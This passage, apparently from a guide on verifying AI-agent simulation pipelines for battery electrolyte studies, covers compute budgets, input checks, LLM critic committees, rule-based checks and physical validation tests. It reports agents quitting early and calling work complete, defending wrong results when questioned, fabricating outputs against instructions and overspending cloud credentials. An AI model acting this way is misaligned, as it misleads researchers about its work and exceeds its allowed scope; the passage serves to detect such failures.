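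Limits on a single job should allow extra time, because clusters stop a job that exceeds its requested time and the unfinished work may be lost. *SafeWall* (Xu, Papka and Lan, 2026) therefore adds a safety buffer to predicted running times. If each battery run uses one node, the group could request 25 hours for a run expected to take 20. The group should also have LAMMPS save restart files, so that a job that runs out of time can continue from the last one.

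A cap works only if usage is measured accurately and promptly. In Kim's trial phase, accounting from the cluster's scheduler alone under-reported computing by more than half, so the main experiment used the records of completed jobs. Cloud billing alerts can come too late because they lag about a day behind the spending. Wiggers (*AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, InfoQ, 2026) describes an agent that set up $6,531 of oversized infrastructure within 24 hours, so an alert could have come after the money was spent.

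Kim's agents received a warning at 75% of their spending limit and were stopped at 100%. The warning gives an agent time to save its work and write up what it has. Without one, the output may look complete when it is unfinished. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) mentions the coding system SWE-agent, which automatically submits whatever edits exist when a run exceeds its budget. The run record should therefore show whether the run was completed or stopped at its limit.

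### When the bill differs from the estimate

After the runs, the group should compare the node-hours used with the estimate, both in total and for each run. A total of 240 node-hours instead of 360 could mean that the launcher dropped one of the three concentrations, leaving 12 runs of 20 node-hours each. But the total can match the estimate even if one run failed at once and another took twice as long as planned.

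If the plan specifies a time step of 2 femtoseconds, deviations in a single run could have these causes:

| Node-hours (expected: 20) | Possible cause |
|---|---|
| Almost none | The program stopped at an input error, or the run never started |
| About 2 | The run has a tenth of the planned length, perhaps because the pilot settings are still in place |
| About 13 | The time step is 3 femtoseconds, so the run needs a third fewer steps |
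| About 40 | The time step is 1 femtosecond, or the run crashed near the end and started again |

A run that uses too little compute is often a more serious problem than one that uses too much. Park and colleagues class a 1-femtosecond timestep as harmless because it only wastes time, but a 3-femtosecond timestep as a silent error that corrupts the physics. The simulation program in Kim's study could report success after a fatal input error, so Kim checked that each job had produced the expected output files.

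Agents also save money by stopping too early. In the tests of Paimon, the orchestrator didn't extend four of the runs that needed an extra nanosecond, citing the user's request for a "quick" simulation. Three of the four reports warned that the fit was inadequate, but the fourth gave its value of D without a warning. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects that ended after spending less than half of their budget for model calls. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its paper again.

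Skipping a step can also raise the bill unexpectedly. Park and colleagues gave the same diffusion task to a single agent, which used only 55% as many output tokens from the main model as Paimon did. But in four of its 30 runs, the agent left out a step that speeds up the preparation of the liquid by temporarily making the hydrogen atoms heavier, and the preparation took twice as long.

Many mistakes don't change the cost of a run. A run at 330 K takes about as many node-hours as one at 300 K, so the group has to check the input file to find a wrong temperature.

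## Checking the setup before a simulation runs

A wrong temperature in an input file takes a few seconds to correct before the job starts, but if it is found after the run, it has wasted 20 node-hours, or 360 if all 18 files contain it. LAMMPS will run at 330 K even if the group wanted 300 K, so a separate check has to compare each file with the group's intended settings.

Either a language model or ordinary code can make this comparison. Paimon, the atomistic simulation system that Park and colleagues built at Seoul National University, relies mostly on language models. *Reliability by Architecture*, a study from Stanford University, uses code for as much of the checking as possible.

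### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park and colleagues sort errors by their effect on the result. A benign error leaves the result valid. A loud error crashes the simulation or gives obviously absurd numbers, as a liquid at 3,000 K instead of 300 K would. The third kind is the silent error, such as a fit to the wrong part of the MSD curve. A single setting can cause all three. Suppose the instruction asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds (fs):

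| Time step in the script | Kind of error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fs | Benign | The run needs twice as many steps, but the result is valid |
| 3 fs | Silent | The run finishes with the wrong physics |
| 10 fs | Loud | The run crashes |

The fastest motion in an organic liquid is the stretching of carbon–hydrogen bonds, which takes about 11 fs per vibration. For an ideal spring, the usual method of moving the atoms becomes unstable when the time step exceeds the vibration period divided by π, or about 3.5 fs here. A step of 10 fs is far above this limit, so the atoms fly apart. At 3 fs, the bonds hold together and the simulation keeps running, but the bonds vibrate about 20% too fast.

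Even the requested time step of 2 fs can be wrong. Paimon's procedure uses 2 fs only while the hydrogen atoms have three times their normal mass, which slows their vibration, and switches to 1 fs when their normal mass is restored. Checking only the time-step line would therefore miss an incorrect 2 fs step in the second stage.

Some silent errors are visible only in the script. In one test, Paimon's agent had to write a LAMMPS script that records the mean squared displacement (MSD) of lithium ions. The command's `com` option can correct for drift of the whole box of liquid, but it does so by subtracting the motion of the selected atoms' centre of mass. Here the selected atoms are the lithium ions alone, so the option also removes part of their real diffusion. If N ions move independently, the measured MSD is 1 − 1/N times its true value, which is 5% too low for 20 ions. The run still takes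 the usual time, the curve looks normal and the diffusion coefficient D has a reasonable size.

Asking the agent whether its setup is right doesn't help much. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher new to the field simulated graphene growth with help from GPT and Claude. GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s, and the error remained through 13 further prompts. The correct speed can be calculated from the gas flow, pressure, temperature and tube width. Using the furnace temperature of 1,273 K instead of the inlet temperature of 300 K gives 14.6 m/s, which may be how the error arose.

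In another case from the project, the model showed graphene covering the surface about 200 times too fast. The agent defended its results through three versions of the model, with sophisticated arguments about how fast the reaction ran relative to gas transport. Chiang and He therefore never accepted an agent's explanation as evidence. They set a numerical criterion before each stage and checked it against hand calculations, conservation laws or published values.

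### Critics that vote before a job starts

Paimon gives the review to separate language-model calls. Before its LAMMPS executor can submit a job, a committee of critics examines the script. The other executors face the same review when they try to close a subtask. Each critic receives the subtask's instruction and the full history of what the executor did, and casts one of four votes:

- **Pass:** the executor followed the instruction, and the critic found no errors.
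- **Concern:** something may be wrong, for example because the executor never looked at its output files.
- **Reject:** there is a definite error.
- **Malicious:** the executor knows that it failed and is making up results to get past the automatic checks.

A fixed rule turns the votes into a verdict. One Malicious vote means Fail. One Reject vote, or Concern votes from more than half of the critics, means Revise, and the executor receives a summary of the objections so it can try again. Any other combination means Pass. The committee in the tests had two members, both GPT-5, so a single Concern vote was exactly half and didn't stop a job.

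The critics check the script against the subtask's instruction. If the orchestrator has already written 330 K into that instruction, this check gives them no reason to flag the temperature.

Park and colleagues tested the arrangement on three LAMMPS tasks, with 100 scripts for each configuration. The basic executor ran on the smaller GPT-5-mini and could consult the LAMMPS manual. The researchers first added an annotator, a GPT-5 call that writes guidance onto the manual page for the current subtask. They then added the critics. Another language model graded each script against yes-or-no criteria.

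- **Lithium MSD.** The annotator raised the pass rate from 1% to 66%. Every failed script from the basic executor had misused the `com` option, and this mistake became rare.
- **Thermal conductivity.** The pass rate was 42% for the basic executor, 72% with the annotator and 95% with the critics as well. The most common mistake was a missing option called `virial`, which the critics found by comparing the script with the manual.
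- **Copper deposition.** This script has to divide a slab of material into regions that follow different rules. The pass rate went from zero to 19% with the annotator and 34% with the critics. With GPT-5.4 in every role, it reached 64% of 50 scripts.

In the configurations with critics, the researchers collected only scripts that the committee had approved. Of these, 5 out of 100 were faulty for thermal conductivity and 66 out of 100 for copper deposition. With the stronger models, 18 out of 50 approved copper scripts were still faulty. One cause was that the annotator reads the manual one page at a time, while the manual uses separate pages to explain regions and a restriction on where new atoms may enter.

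The annotator and critics also used a more capable model than the executor, so the gains combine the effects of extra review and a better model. Running the executor on GPT-5 without critics would show how much the review contributes by itself, but this configuration was not tested.

Three human experts then ran and graded five scripts from each of the ten configurations without seeing the automatic grades, and they agreed with those grades on all 50 scripts. All five basic lithium scripts contained silent errors. The five copper scripts from the strongest configuration had no silent errors and two loud ones. Loud errors are preferable because the agent can detect a crash and try again. But five scripts is a very small sample. If 45% of such scripts had silent errors, a sample of five would still contain none about one time in 20.

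The critics were also in place for Paimon's 30 full lithium-diffusion runs, of which 22 had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent ones. The single agent that did the same task had 12 silent errors and one loud error in its 30 runs. This compares two whole systems, so the difference can't all be attributed to the critics. A separate test, which replaced the long simulations with stored results, better isolated the critics' effect. Among the runs that reached the last stage, the share that reported a wrong D within a factor of two of the right one fell from 17.8% without the critics to 7.5% with them.

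### Ordinary code as the checker

*Reliability by Architecture* uses GEOS, an open-source simulator, to study carbon dioxide stored underground. It identifies four ways in which language models fail when they write or repair an input file:

1. The model writes something the simulator can't accept, such as a command from an older version. GEOS has roughly 275 types of input element and nearly 3,000 attributes.
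2. Each part is valid, but the parts don't fit together or don't match the request. A realistic permeability might be in the wrong layer of rock.
3. A repair breaks something that worked. During development, a model rewrote a file to remove some warnings and also removed the event that drove the solver. GEOS then exited without computing a single time step.
4. The simulation finishes, and nobody notices that the setup was wrong.

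The study's answer is to leave to the language model only the work that needs interpretation.

| Stage | Language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the input | Extracts the parameters from the request and writes the parts that no rule covers | Builds the other parts, converts units and corrects references between parts |
| Physical setup | Supplies the requested values | Calculates starting pressures and well settings from the properties of the fluid |
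| Repair | Proposes a local edit if no standard correction applies | Rejects edits that break the file's structure or remove required content |
| Acceptance | May write a summary | Runs the checks that decide |

Before a run, the code checks whether the input file has a structure that GEOS accepts, whether the values are physically possible, and whether they match the request. An injection rate of 10 kg/s would pass the first two checks but fail the third if the user had asked for 2 kg/s.

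In one case, a request specified injecting carbon dioxide at 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection, but the generated files set the rate to 5 or 10 kg/s and never stopped the injection. The results still passed a test for conservation of mass, because the simulated store gained exactly as much carbon dioxide as the wells injected.

In the main experiment, the system made 20 attempts in each of four configurations, half on a rising plume of gas and half on a pair of wells. A simulation was accepted only if it finished and passed every check.

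| Configuration | Valid file structure | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation and example files | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that also corrects the structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that also calculates the physical setup | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documentation corrected the syntax of the files but not the physical conditions they specified. In the third configuration, all ten plume files had the wrong starting pressure and temperature, and none of the ten well files had acceptable well pressures. The last step succeeded because those calculations were moved into code. However, the researchers had used the same two problems while writing the code, so results would probably be worse on a new kind of problem.

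The repair tests have the same weakness, because the researchers planted only defects that the system could already repair. It corrected all three, each with one edit, and left valid files alone.

Another test shows why the code examines inputs as well as results. The researchers switched off the pre-run checks and planted seven defects, one at a time. Four crashed GEOS and one failed the checks on the results. The two that went undetected were a negative density for the solid rock and a sealing layer given the permeability of the storage layer, so that it was no longer a seal.

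### What rules miss and what critics miss

A rule catches only the mistakes its writer had in mind. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had agents build factory models in 243 attempts. Thirty of the models ran but gave wrong answers, so a check that each model could be built and run caught none of them. After seeing which errors had occurred, the researchers wrote eight rules, which flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models but also 21 of the 207 valid ones.

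Fifteen of those 16 were the same mistake, counting a worker as busy during a break, and one rule found it every time. The other flagged model had the wrong time unit, which happened to trigger an unrelated rule. No rule could detect a misread request. In one task, the request said that demand had doubled, and the starting model already included the increase. All nine attempts doubled demand again.

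Rules can also be too loose. The GEOS system compares permeabilities with the request, but the check passes if at least one value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested one. This catches most unit conversion errors but doesn't verify that each layer has the right value.

Code can go further if the simulator's input has a regular structure. In MOOSE, an open-source program for coupled physics, each block of the input adds a known term to the equations. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, wrote code that reconstructs the equations from the file and compares them with the intended ones. The score is

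1 − (total weight of the failed checks) / (total weight of all checks),

where mistakes in the structure of the equations weigh more than wrong parameters. They tested three language models on 220 problems. When the models received only error messages as feedback, 39% to 40% of the cases ran but scored below 0.85. Feedback about the equations reduced this to between 28% and 31%. In real use, though, a language model has to extract the intended equations from the request, so a misreading at that point passes the comparison.

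Critics can find errors that no rule covers. *Reliability by Architecture* tested one on 12 pairs of input files. One file in each pair contradicted the request in a way the existing rules didn't check, and the critic found all 12 contradictions. But it approved only one of the 12 valid files and sent the other 11 to a person. At that rate, 16 or 17 of the battery group's 18 files would need human review even if all were correct. The researchers had required the critic to approve at least 11 of the valid files, so they left it out of the main system.

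*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the same tendency in a larger test on chip designs. It gave 12 language models 114 correct designs and 114 faulty ones. Together, the models rejected 24% of the correct designs and missed 4% of the faulty ones. If two of the 18 battery files were wrong, a critic with these error rates would probably flag both, plus about four correct files, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be false. The models differed widely, with Claude Haiku 5.5 rejecting 2% of the correct designs and GPT-4.1 rejecting 59%.

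Asking the same model five times didn't help, because all five votes were identical for 93% to 94% of the designs. This is a reason to doubt that Paimon gains much from a second GPT-5 critic. In a follow-up test, asking for the reason before the verdict raised the three weaker models' accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. When a model had to give its verdict first, it rarely changed that verdict, even when its own explanation contradicted it.

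In a simulation pipeline, it makes sense to run the rules first, since they take almost no time and always give the same answer for the same files. A critic can then read the files that pass, together with the original question. It should quote the input line and the part of the question that conflict, so that a person can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. When an objection is right, somebody can write a rule for it, so that the next run doesn't depend on the critic finding that problem.

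The group should test a critic on mistakes that agents really made, because artificial ones can be easier to catch. On the same 42 chip designs, Mahmud's models missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones.

### A list for the battery simulations

Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, offer a good starting point for checking LAMMPS scripts. Their software puts a script into a standard form, checks its syntax and runs it for ten steps. An expert then checks the script against a list of physical criteria. In their hardest task, a projectile hitting a niobium target, 48 of 80 scripts passed the syntax check, 13 ran and one was correct.

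When agents could run the automatic checks as a tool, they wrote five correct scripts out of six. The sixth passed every automatic check even though its simulation box was 3.3 times too long in each direction, giving it about 36 times the intended volume. The expert's list is therefore still necessary, although code can check many of its items.

For the 18 battery runs, the list could look like this. The last column gives mistakes that LAMMPS would run without an error.

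| Item | What the files should contain | Possible silent error |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The same unit system throughout | A time step of 0.002 in a script whose unit of time is the femtosecond |
| Time step | 2 fs with rigid bonds to hydrogen, otherwise 1 fs | 2 fs with flexible bonds |
| Ensemble (the quantities the simulation holds constant) | 300 K throughout, with constant pressure first and constant volume for the measurement | A final temperature of 330 K |
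| Charges | A total of zero, and the same treatment of both salts | Reduced charges for only one salt |
| Box size | The planned number of molecules, and similar widths in all runs | A smaller box for one salt |
| Equilibration | The planned length in nanoseconds | A number of steps copied from a script with a longer time step |
| Agreement with the question | The salt, concentration and start from the matching row of the checklist | The right file name with the wrong salt inside |

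In LAMMPS, a time step of 0.002 means 2 fs in "metal" units but 0.002 fs in "real" units. If the plan calls for 2 fs and the run uses "real" units by mistake, it still takes the normal 20 node-hours but simulates only a thousandth of the planned time, so the node-hours don't reveal the error. Code should convert every time step to femtoseconds before comparing it with the plan.

**Ensemble.** Running at constant pressure lets the box settle at its natural density. The measurement then needs constant volume, because a box that keeps changing size also moves the ions. Paimon starts the measurement from the moment when the density was closest to its recent average. In tests, an analysis agent sometimes misread the LAMMPS log and picked the wrong moment. These errors disappeared when executors had to include a description of their data in the files they passed on. The battery group can compare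 the volume of each measurement box with the average from the constant-pressure stage.

**Charges.** Some force fields give lithium about 0.8 of its full charge because it otherwise binds too tightly, and this makes the ions move faster. If only one of the salts being compared has reduced charges, its ions may appear faster for that reason alone. Checking that the total charge in every box is zero won't reveal this difference.

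**Box size.** A simulated box repeats itself in all directions, and an ion feels the flow that its own copies cause in the liquid. This makes D too low. The standard correction is

D(true) = D(box) + 2.84 k_B T / (6πηL),

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, η the viscosity and L the width of the box. At 300 K, with a viscosity of 3 mPa·s and a box 4 nm wide, the correction is about 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s. That is half of a D of 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s, so a difference in box width could look like a difference between the salts.

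**Equilibration.** Paimon's procedure for a lithium salt in carbonate solvents allows 1 ns with heavy hydrogen and then 0.4 ns with normal hydrogen before the measurement. A thicker liquid may need much longer. The group can use the pilot run to see when the density stops drifting and set the equilibration time accordingly.

**Agreement with the question.** The group asked for concentrations in moles per litre. A script can check these by dividing the number of salt units in each box by Avogadro's number and the volume, which is calculated from an estimated density at first and measured once the box has settled. This would catch an unreported switch to moles per kilogram of solvent. The script should also confirm that the three starts of each mixture have different random seeds, because three copies of one run would agree almost perfectly and make the statistical error look tiny.

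Before relying on the list, the group can change the temperature in one file to 330 K and see whether the check stops the run. The pipeline should repeat every check on the list whenever an agent edits a file. Suppose a run crashes during an equilibration of 500,000 steps at 2 fs, and the executor halves the time step to 1 fs. This may prevent the crash, but unless the executor also doubles the number of steps, the liquid will equilibrate for 0.5 ns instead of 1 ns.

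## Checking the numbers a simulation returns

The battery group's 18 input files have passed their checks, and the analysis agent has returned 18 values of D. A value can still be wrong because the time step was too long or the program solved the wrong equation, and a difference between the salts can be due to chance. Scientists had tests for all of these problems long before language models, and most need only a small share of the computing used for the runs. Agents rarely use them unprompted. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) read the records of agents trying to reproduce published physics in *PRBench*, and found almost no checks against known limits or simple special cases.

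### Halving the grid or the time step

Many simulation programs divide space into a grid and calculate values only at its points. As the grid spacing h shrinks, the result f should approach the exact solution of the equations:

f(h) ≈ f(exact) + C hᵖ

The exponent p is the order of the method, and C is a constant. The formula has three unknowns, so it takes three grids to find them. Suppose a simulation returns 1.120 on a coarse grid, 1.030 after the spacing is halved, and 1.0075 after it is halved again. The changes are 0.090 and 0.0225, so

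2ᵖ = 0.090 / 0.0225 = 4, which gives p = 2.

Each halving therefore cuts the error to a quarter. The remaining error on the finest grid is 0.0225 / (2² − 1) = 0.0075, and the estimate of the exact solution is 1.0075 − 0.0075 = 1.000. This step is called Richardson extrapolation.

Two grids would not be enough. From 1.030 and 1.0075 alone, a first-order method would point to 0.985 and a second-order method to 1.000.

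The observed order can be used to test a program, because the designers of a numerical method know what p should be. *Solving BDNK diffusion using physics-informed neural networks* (2026), which simulates relativistic fluids, gives the expected order as 2 where the solution is smooth and 1 where it has a sudden jump. If a second-order program gives p = 1 on a smooth problem, somebody should look for a mistake, perhaps at the boundaries.

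A pipeline can run this test by itself. *The hydrodynamical response of cold circumgalactic clouds to quasar radiation* (2026) simulates every gas cloud at three levels of refinement and extrapolates. If a cloud does not meet the convergence criteria, its simulation runs again one level finer.

Molecular dynamics results depend on the box width L, even though the method has no spatial grid. In the liquid from the previous section, a box 4 nm wide lowers D by about 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/L, so p = 1. If the true D is 1.00 × 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s, the 4 nm box gives 0.50 and an 8 nm box gives 0.75 in units of 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s. Extrapolation then gives 0.75 + 0.25 / (2 − 1) = 1.00. The wider box holds eight times as many atoms, so the group may have enough computing time for only one such comparison per salt.

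Refining a simulation's resolution shows only how accurately the program solved the equations it was given. It won't reveal a wrong input, such as a temperature of 330 K instead of the intended 300 K, because the run converges equally well at either temperature.

### Conservation of mass and energy

Whatever enters a simulated system must either leave it or stay inside. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, includes heat-flow simulators whose developers run a set of tests after every change to the code. One test checks that the heat entering equals the heat stored plus the heat lost, to within one part in a billion.

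For the battery liquid, the group can switch off the thermostat for a short run and watch the total energy, which should fluctuate around a constant value. The usual method of moving the atoms is second-order, so halving the time step should cut the fluctuations to about a quarter. This is a more sensitive test of the time step than comparing values of D, because random scatter in D would hide a small effect.

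Net momentum also inflates the mean squared displacement (MSD). If the whole liquid drifts at 0.08 m/s, it moves 8 Å in 10 ns and adds 64 Å² to the MSD. Diffusion with a coefficient of 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s contributes 600 Å² in that time, so the MSD is more than 10% too high. Subtracting the motion of the whole liquid's centre of mass removes the error.

A simulation can conserve everything and still be wrong, as happened in the carbon dioxide runs with the wrong injection rate. In Chiang and He's graphene project, the mass balance was almost perfect even when graphene grew far too fast. The balance confirmed that no methane had vanished from the model, but it didn't test whether the methane reacted at the right rate.

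### Cases with a known answer

Switching off part of the physics or taking a quantity to an extreme makes some problems simple enough to solve by hand, and the simulation must then match the hand calculation. In *SciResearch-Eval*, for example, the simulated surface of a thick plate under constant heating must warm by (2q/e)√(t/π), to within 0.5%, where q is the heat flow per unit area, e measures how readily the material takes up heat, and t is the time.

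*Reliability by Architecture* compares the GEOS simulator with an exact solution for fluid draining out of a loaded porous layer. The largest error was 1.07%. This is evidence that the simulator is accurate, but no agent took part in the test, so it provides no evidence that an agent would set up a problem correctly.

A test of this kind would have exposed another error in the graphene project. The simulation followed methane through a furnace tube in which the gas heats up by 970 K and its density falls to about a quarter. To conserve methane, the transport term has to include the density ρ:

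∇·(ρuY), where u is the velocity of the gas and Y the fraction of methane in it.

Without guidance from the literature, GPT and Claude both wrote the convection term for methane as ∇·(uY). That form works for a liquid of constant density, but in an expanding gas it creates or destroys methane. The error produced a dip in methane just above the copper surface. In an attempted repair that left diffusion dominant, methane fell to 27% of its inlet value. Both results looked like real chemistry because the reaction should use up methane at the surface.

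Switching the reaction off tests for this error. Methane should then be equally abundant at both ends of the tube, because nothing consumes it. Chiang and He recommend treating any difference above 0.01% as a sign of the error, whatever the agent says about it. Their corrected model passed this test.

The battery simulation has a convenient limit at very short times, before an ion has felt its neighbours. Its MSD is then

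MSD = (3k_BT/m) t²

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and m the mass of a lithium ion. At 300 K this gives about 0.0027 Å² after 5 femtoseconds, whatever the force field. At 330 K the value would be 10% higher. The group needs a short run that records positions every femtosecond, and it checks the temperature, the mass, the units and the averaging together.

Published values are the other source of known answers. A published simulation with the same force field is a better first comparison than a measured D, because comparing against it tests only the procedure and not the force field.

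The published value may itself be wrong. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Haonan Huang (2026) had agents recompute results from 111 papers that used the quantum-calculation package Quantum ESPRESSO. Of 571 values, 75.8% came within 5% of the published one. The agents chose which claims to test in their two to four hours, so this rate probably leaves out harder cases. For one property of tungsten disulfide, the agent got 429 meV (a unit of energy), while the paper reported 571 meV. Experiments give 400 to 410 meV, which is closer to the agent's value. The agent had also matched the paper's value for a sister material to within 2%, which suggests that its procedure was sound.

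Comparing more than one quantity also helps. In a nuclear-physics task in *PRBench*, an agent replaced the required equations with a simpler model. The total binding energies and sizes of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, when the task allowed an error of 0.5 MeV. For the battery, a simulation may get the density of the liquid right but show the ions moving far too slowly.

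### Random scatter

Suppose that at one concentration, after the correction for box size, the salts have D = 1.00 and D = 1.20 (in 10⁻¹⁰ m²/s). Each value is an average over three starts with a standard error of 0.08, the typical distance between such an average and the one that endless starts would give. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.08² + 0.08²) = 0.113,

so the difference of 0.20 is 0.20 / 0.113 = 1.8 combined standard errors.

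With many starts, a difference of about 2 standard errors would be significant at the 5% level, meaning that two identical salts would differ by at least that much only one time in 20. But three starts per salt give only a rough estimate of the scatter. Each salt contributes two degrees of freedom (its number of starts minus one), and with four in total the threshold rises to 2.8 standard errors. Two identical salts would differ by at least 1.8 standard errors about 15% of the time.

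Three starts are too few to tell whether the salts are equally fast. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to 0.51, so the second salt could be slightly slower than the first or about 50% faster.

Adding starts narrows the interval slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of starts. Twelve starts would halve the standard errors but require four times as many runs. The table assumes that the scatter stays the same and the observed difference remains 0.20. Its fifth column gives the chance that the test would detect a real difference of 0.20.

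| Starts per mixture | Standard error of each D | Difference in combined standard errors | Needed at the 5% level | Chance of detection | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 1.8 | 2.8 | About 1 in 4 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.057 | 2.5 | 2.2 | About 6 in 10 | 36 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 3.5 | 2.1 | About 9 in 10 | 72 |

The group also makes three comparisons, one per concentration. If the salts were identical, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³ = 14%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by three. With twelve starts, a ratio of 3.5 would still pass the stricter threshold.

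Agents can easily report an uncertainty that is too small. A program that fits a straight line to the MSD curve usually prints an uncertainty for the slope, but neighbouring points on the curve come from nearly the same movements of the same ions, so the fit overstates how much evidence they provide. The spread between independent starts avoids this problem but leaves out every error the starts share, such as the error from a force field that binds lithium too tightly.

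### Asking the agent to reconsider

When a result looks odd, the easiest response is to ask the agent whether the result is right. Chiang and He asked Claude this about the graphene surface and documented what happened.

The agent had repeatedly discussed the factor (1 − θ), where θ is the share of the surface already covered, but left it out of the deposition rate in the model's first version. This factor slows growth as free space runs out. A later version included it but calculated the gas density with an inverted formula, and the surface was 98.5% covered after half a second.

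Claude defended these results too, and its argument only became more elaborate when the researchers asked again. In GPT's simulation, a faulty density formula had reduced the reaction almost to zero, so the methane level did not change at all. GPT used the same kind of argument as Claude to explain the unchanged level.

Dividing the number of growth sites per unit area by the rate at which carbon arrives gives the time the surface needs to fill, which is on the order of 100 seconds. No explanation can reconcile that with half a second. Chiang and He describe one project by one researcher, so their report doesn't show how often agents behave this way, but the pattern appeared in three of their four combinations of model and instructions.

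Asking the same agent to reconsider does not check its result, because the question adds no evidence and the agent still has its earlier explanation in context. A number calculated in another way gives the agent something new to account for. FermiLink's agent corrected its fit only after comparing it with a separate estimate from the spectrum.

A reference calculation can fail as a check if the same agent wrote the program being checked. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 finite-element programs that agents had submitted as finished but that failed an outside test. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared an error or an unverified assumption. The sample contains only failures, so how often this happens among all self-checks is unknown.

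### An automated judge

If agents don't apply the classical tests by themselves, a pipeline can make them compulsory. Chengshuai Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, presents a system with three agents. A Plan Agent turns the request into a file that lists the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary and starting conditions, the quantities to report and the accuracy they need. An Execute Agent writes and runs the code. The Judge Agent has five gates that the plan must pass before anything runs:

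1. The units agree throughout.
2. The boundary and starting conditions are complete and compatible.
3. The problem has one solution, which changes smoothly with the inputs, and the numerical method is stable and converges.
4. The file describes the right type of problem.
5. The available computer can reach the required accuracy.

A plan that fails goes back for up to three redesigns, or the Judge rejects the problem and names the condition it violates. After the run, an audit checks how closely the solution satisfies the equations and whether it conserves the quantities it should, has the right symmetry and stays within physical limits, such as having no negative concentrations.

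For the main test, 12 scientists from 12 institutions each submitted six problems they had already solved with their own tools. The table shows how many the system solved.

| Tasks | With the Judge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 18 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Standard | 27 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Research-level | 19 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| All | 64 of 72 (89%) | 38 of 72 (53%) |

Only one of the eight remaining tasks ended in a wrong answer. The Judge correctly rejected three as having no well-defined solution and turned back two with ambiguous requests. The other two ran out of memory. The third gate contributed the most, since removing it lowered the number of successes from 64 to 50. Removing the audit left that number at 64 but let through six solutions with unphysical features.

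The paper's headline result is a larger effect, a fall in silent failures from 42% to 1.5% "across 134 test cases". These are the 72 tasks, 12 problems used to develop the Judge, and 50 inputs designed to break it. The 42% may describe only the 12 development problems. Without the Judge, the system failed on 5 of those 12 (42%) and on 34 of the 72 tasks (47%). Yang also gives the 42% as 56 of 134, which would require 17 failures among the other 50 inputs, but no table reports how the system did on those without the Judge.

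The 1.5% rate is 2 of 134, but the list of difficult inputs includes three cases that the audit missed, which would make the rate at least 2.2%. A rate over this mixture is hard to interpret because it depends on how many trick inputs the tester adds, so the comparison on the 72 tasks is more useful.

Yang is the sole founder of the company that develops the system, which is declared in the paper as a significant conflict of interest. An independent coordinator collected all the tasks before the first one ran, and the scientists assessed the results against their own, which reduces the risk of bias. However, the system's language model is given as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one part of the paper and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another. An outside group should repeat the test before anyone relies on the 89% figure.

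The failures Yang acknowledges occur when a problem has several solutions close together. For example, a column under heavy load can buckle to either side, but the simulation returned a solution in which it stayed perfectly symmetrical. Yang proposes changing the inputs by 5% and flagging any result that moves by more than half, but has not yet built this in. The error bounds are also valid only if the Plan Agent wrote down the right problem. If it wrongly writes 330 K as the temperature, the result can still pass all five gates.

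### How well agents reproduce published results

Published papers offer a harder test of the whole chain, because the right numbers exist but the agent has to rebuild the calculation that leads to them. Qiu and colleagues collected 30 such tasks from more than 20 research groups at Peking University. Each agent received a paper and instructions, wrote all the code from scratch and ran it, three times per task. These are the scores of the best one, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex:

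| What the score measures | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the method | 5% | 78% |
| Correct code | 30% | 43% |
| Accurate data | 60% | 21% |
| Complete set of files | 5% | 92% |
| Overall | | 34% |

No agent fully reproduced a paper, which would have required scoring above 90% on all four measures. The gap between 92% and 21% matters most to a reader, because a complete and tidy set of files is almost no evidence that its data are right.

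Many of the errors were small. In one task, an agent left out a routine step that reorders data before a Fourier transform. This shifted the simulated laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds, outside the analysis window, so the intensities in that window came out as practically zero. The program reported no error. In several other tasks, the agent abandoned a simulation that wouldn't work and fabricated the output. One agent generated its figures from exponential curves with constants typed into the script, although the instructions prohibited this.

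These agents date from early 2026, and newer ones do better. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 93 tasks using established simulation packages. GPT-6-Astra averaged 59% and fully reproduced 13 papers. It scored 73% for building the model, 69% for running it and only 53% for validation, which here means processing the results and showing that they support the paper's claim. On average, agents did far better in computational materials science (84%) than on radio-frequency filters (34%), which gives the battery group some reason for optimism. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), agents also had to plan the research, and the best one passed 46 of 168 attempts.

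Running code that somebody else has published is much easier than writing it, so a pipeline that can rerun a paper's code has not shown that it could have written that code. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* tests the easier task, and its developers declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did very well with Claude Code.

### What a repetition rules out

A repetition can only reveal mistakes in the parts that change.

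| What changes | Mistakes it can reveal | What both versions share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the machine | Missing files, old results left in a folder | Every scientific mistake |
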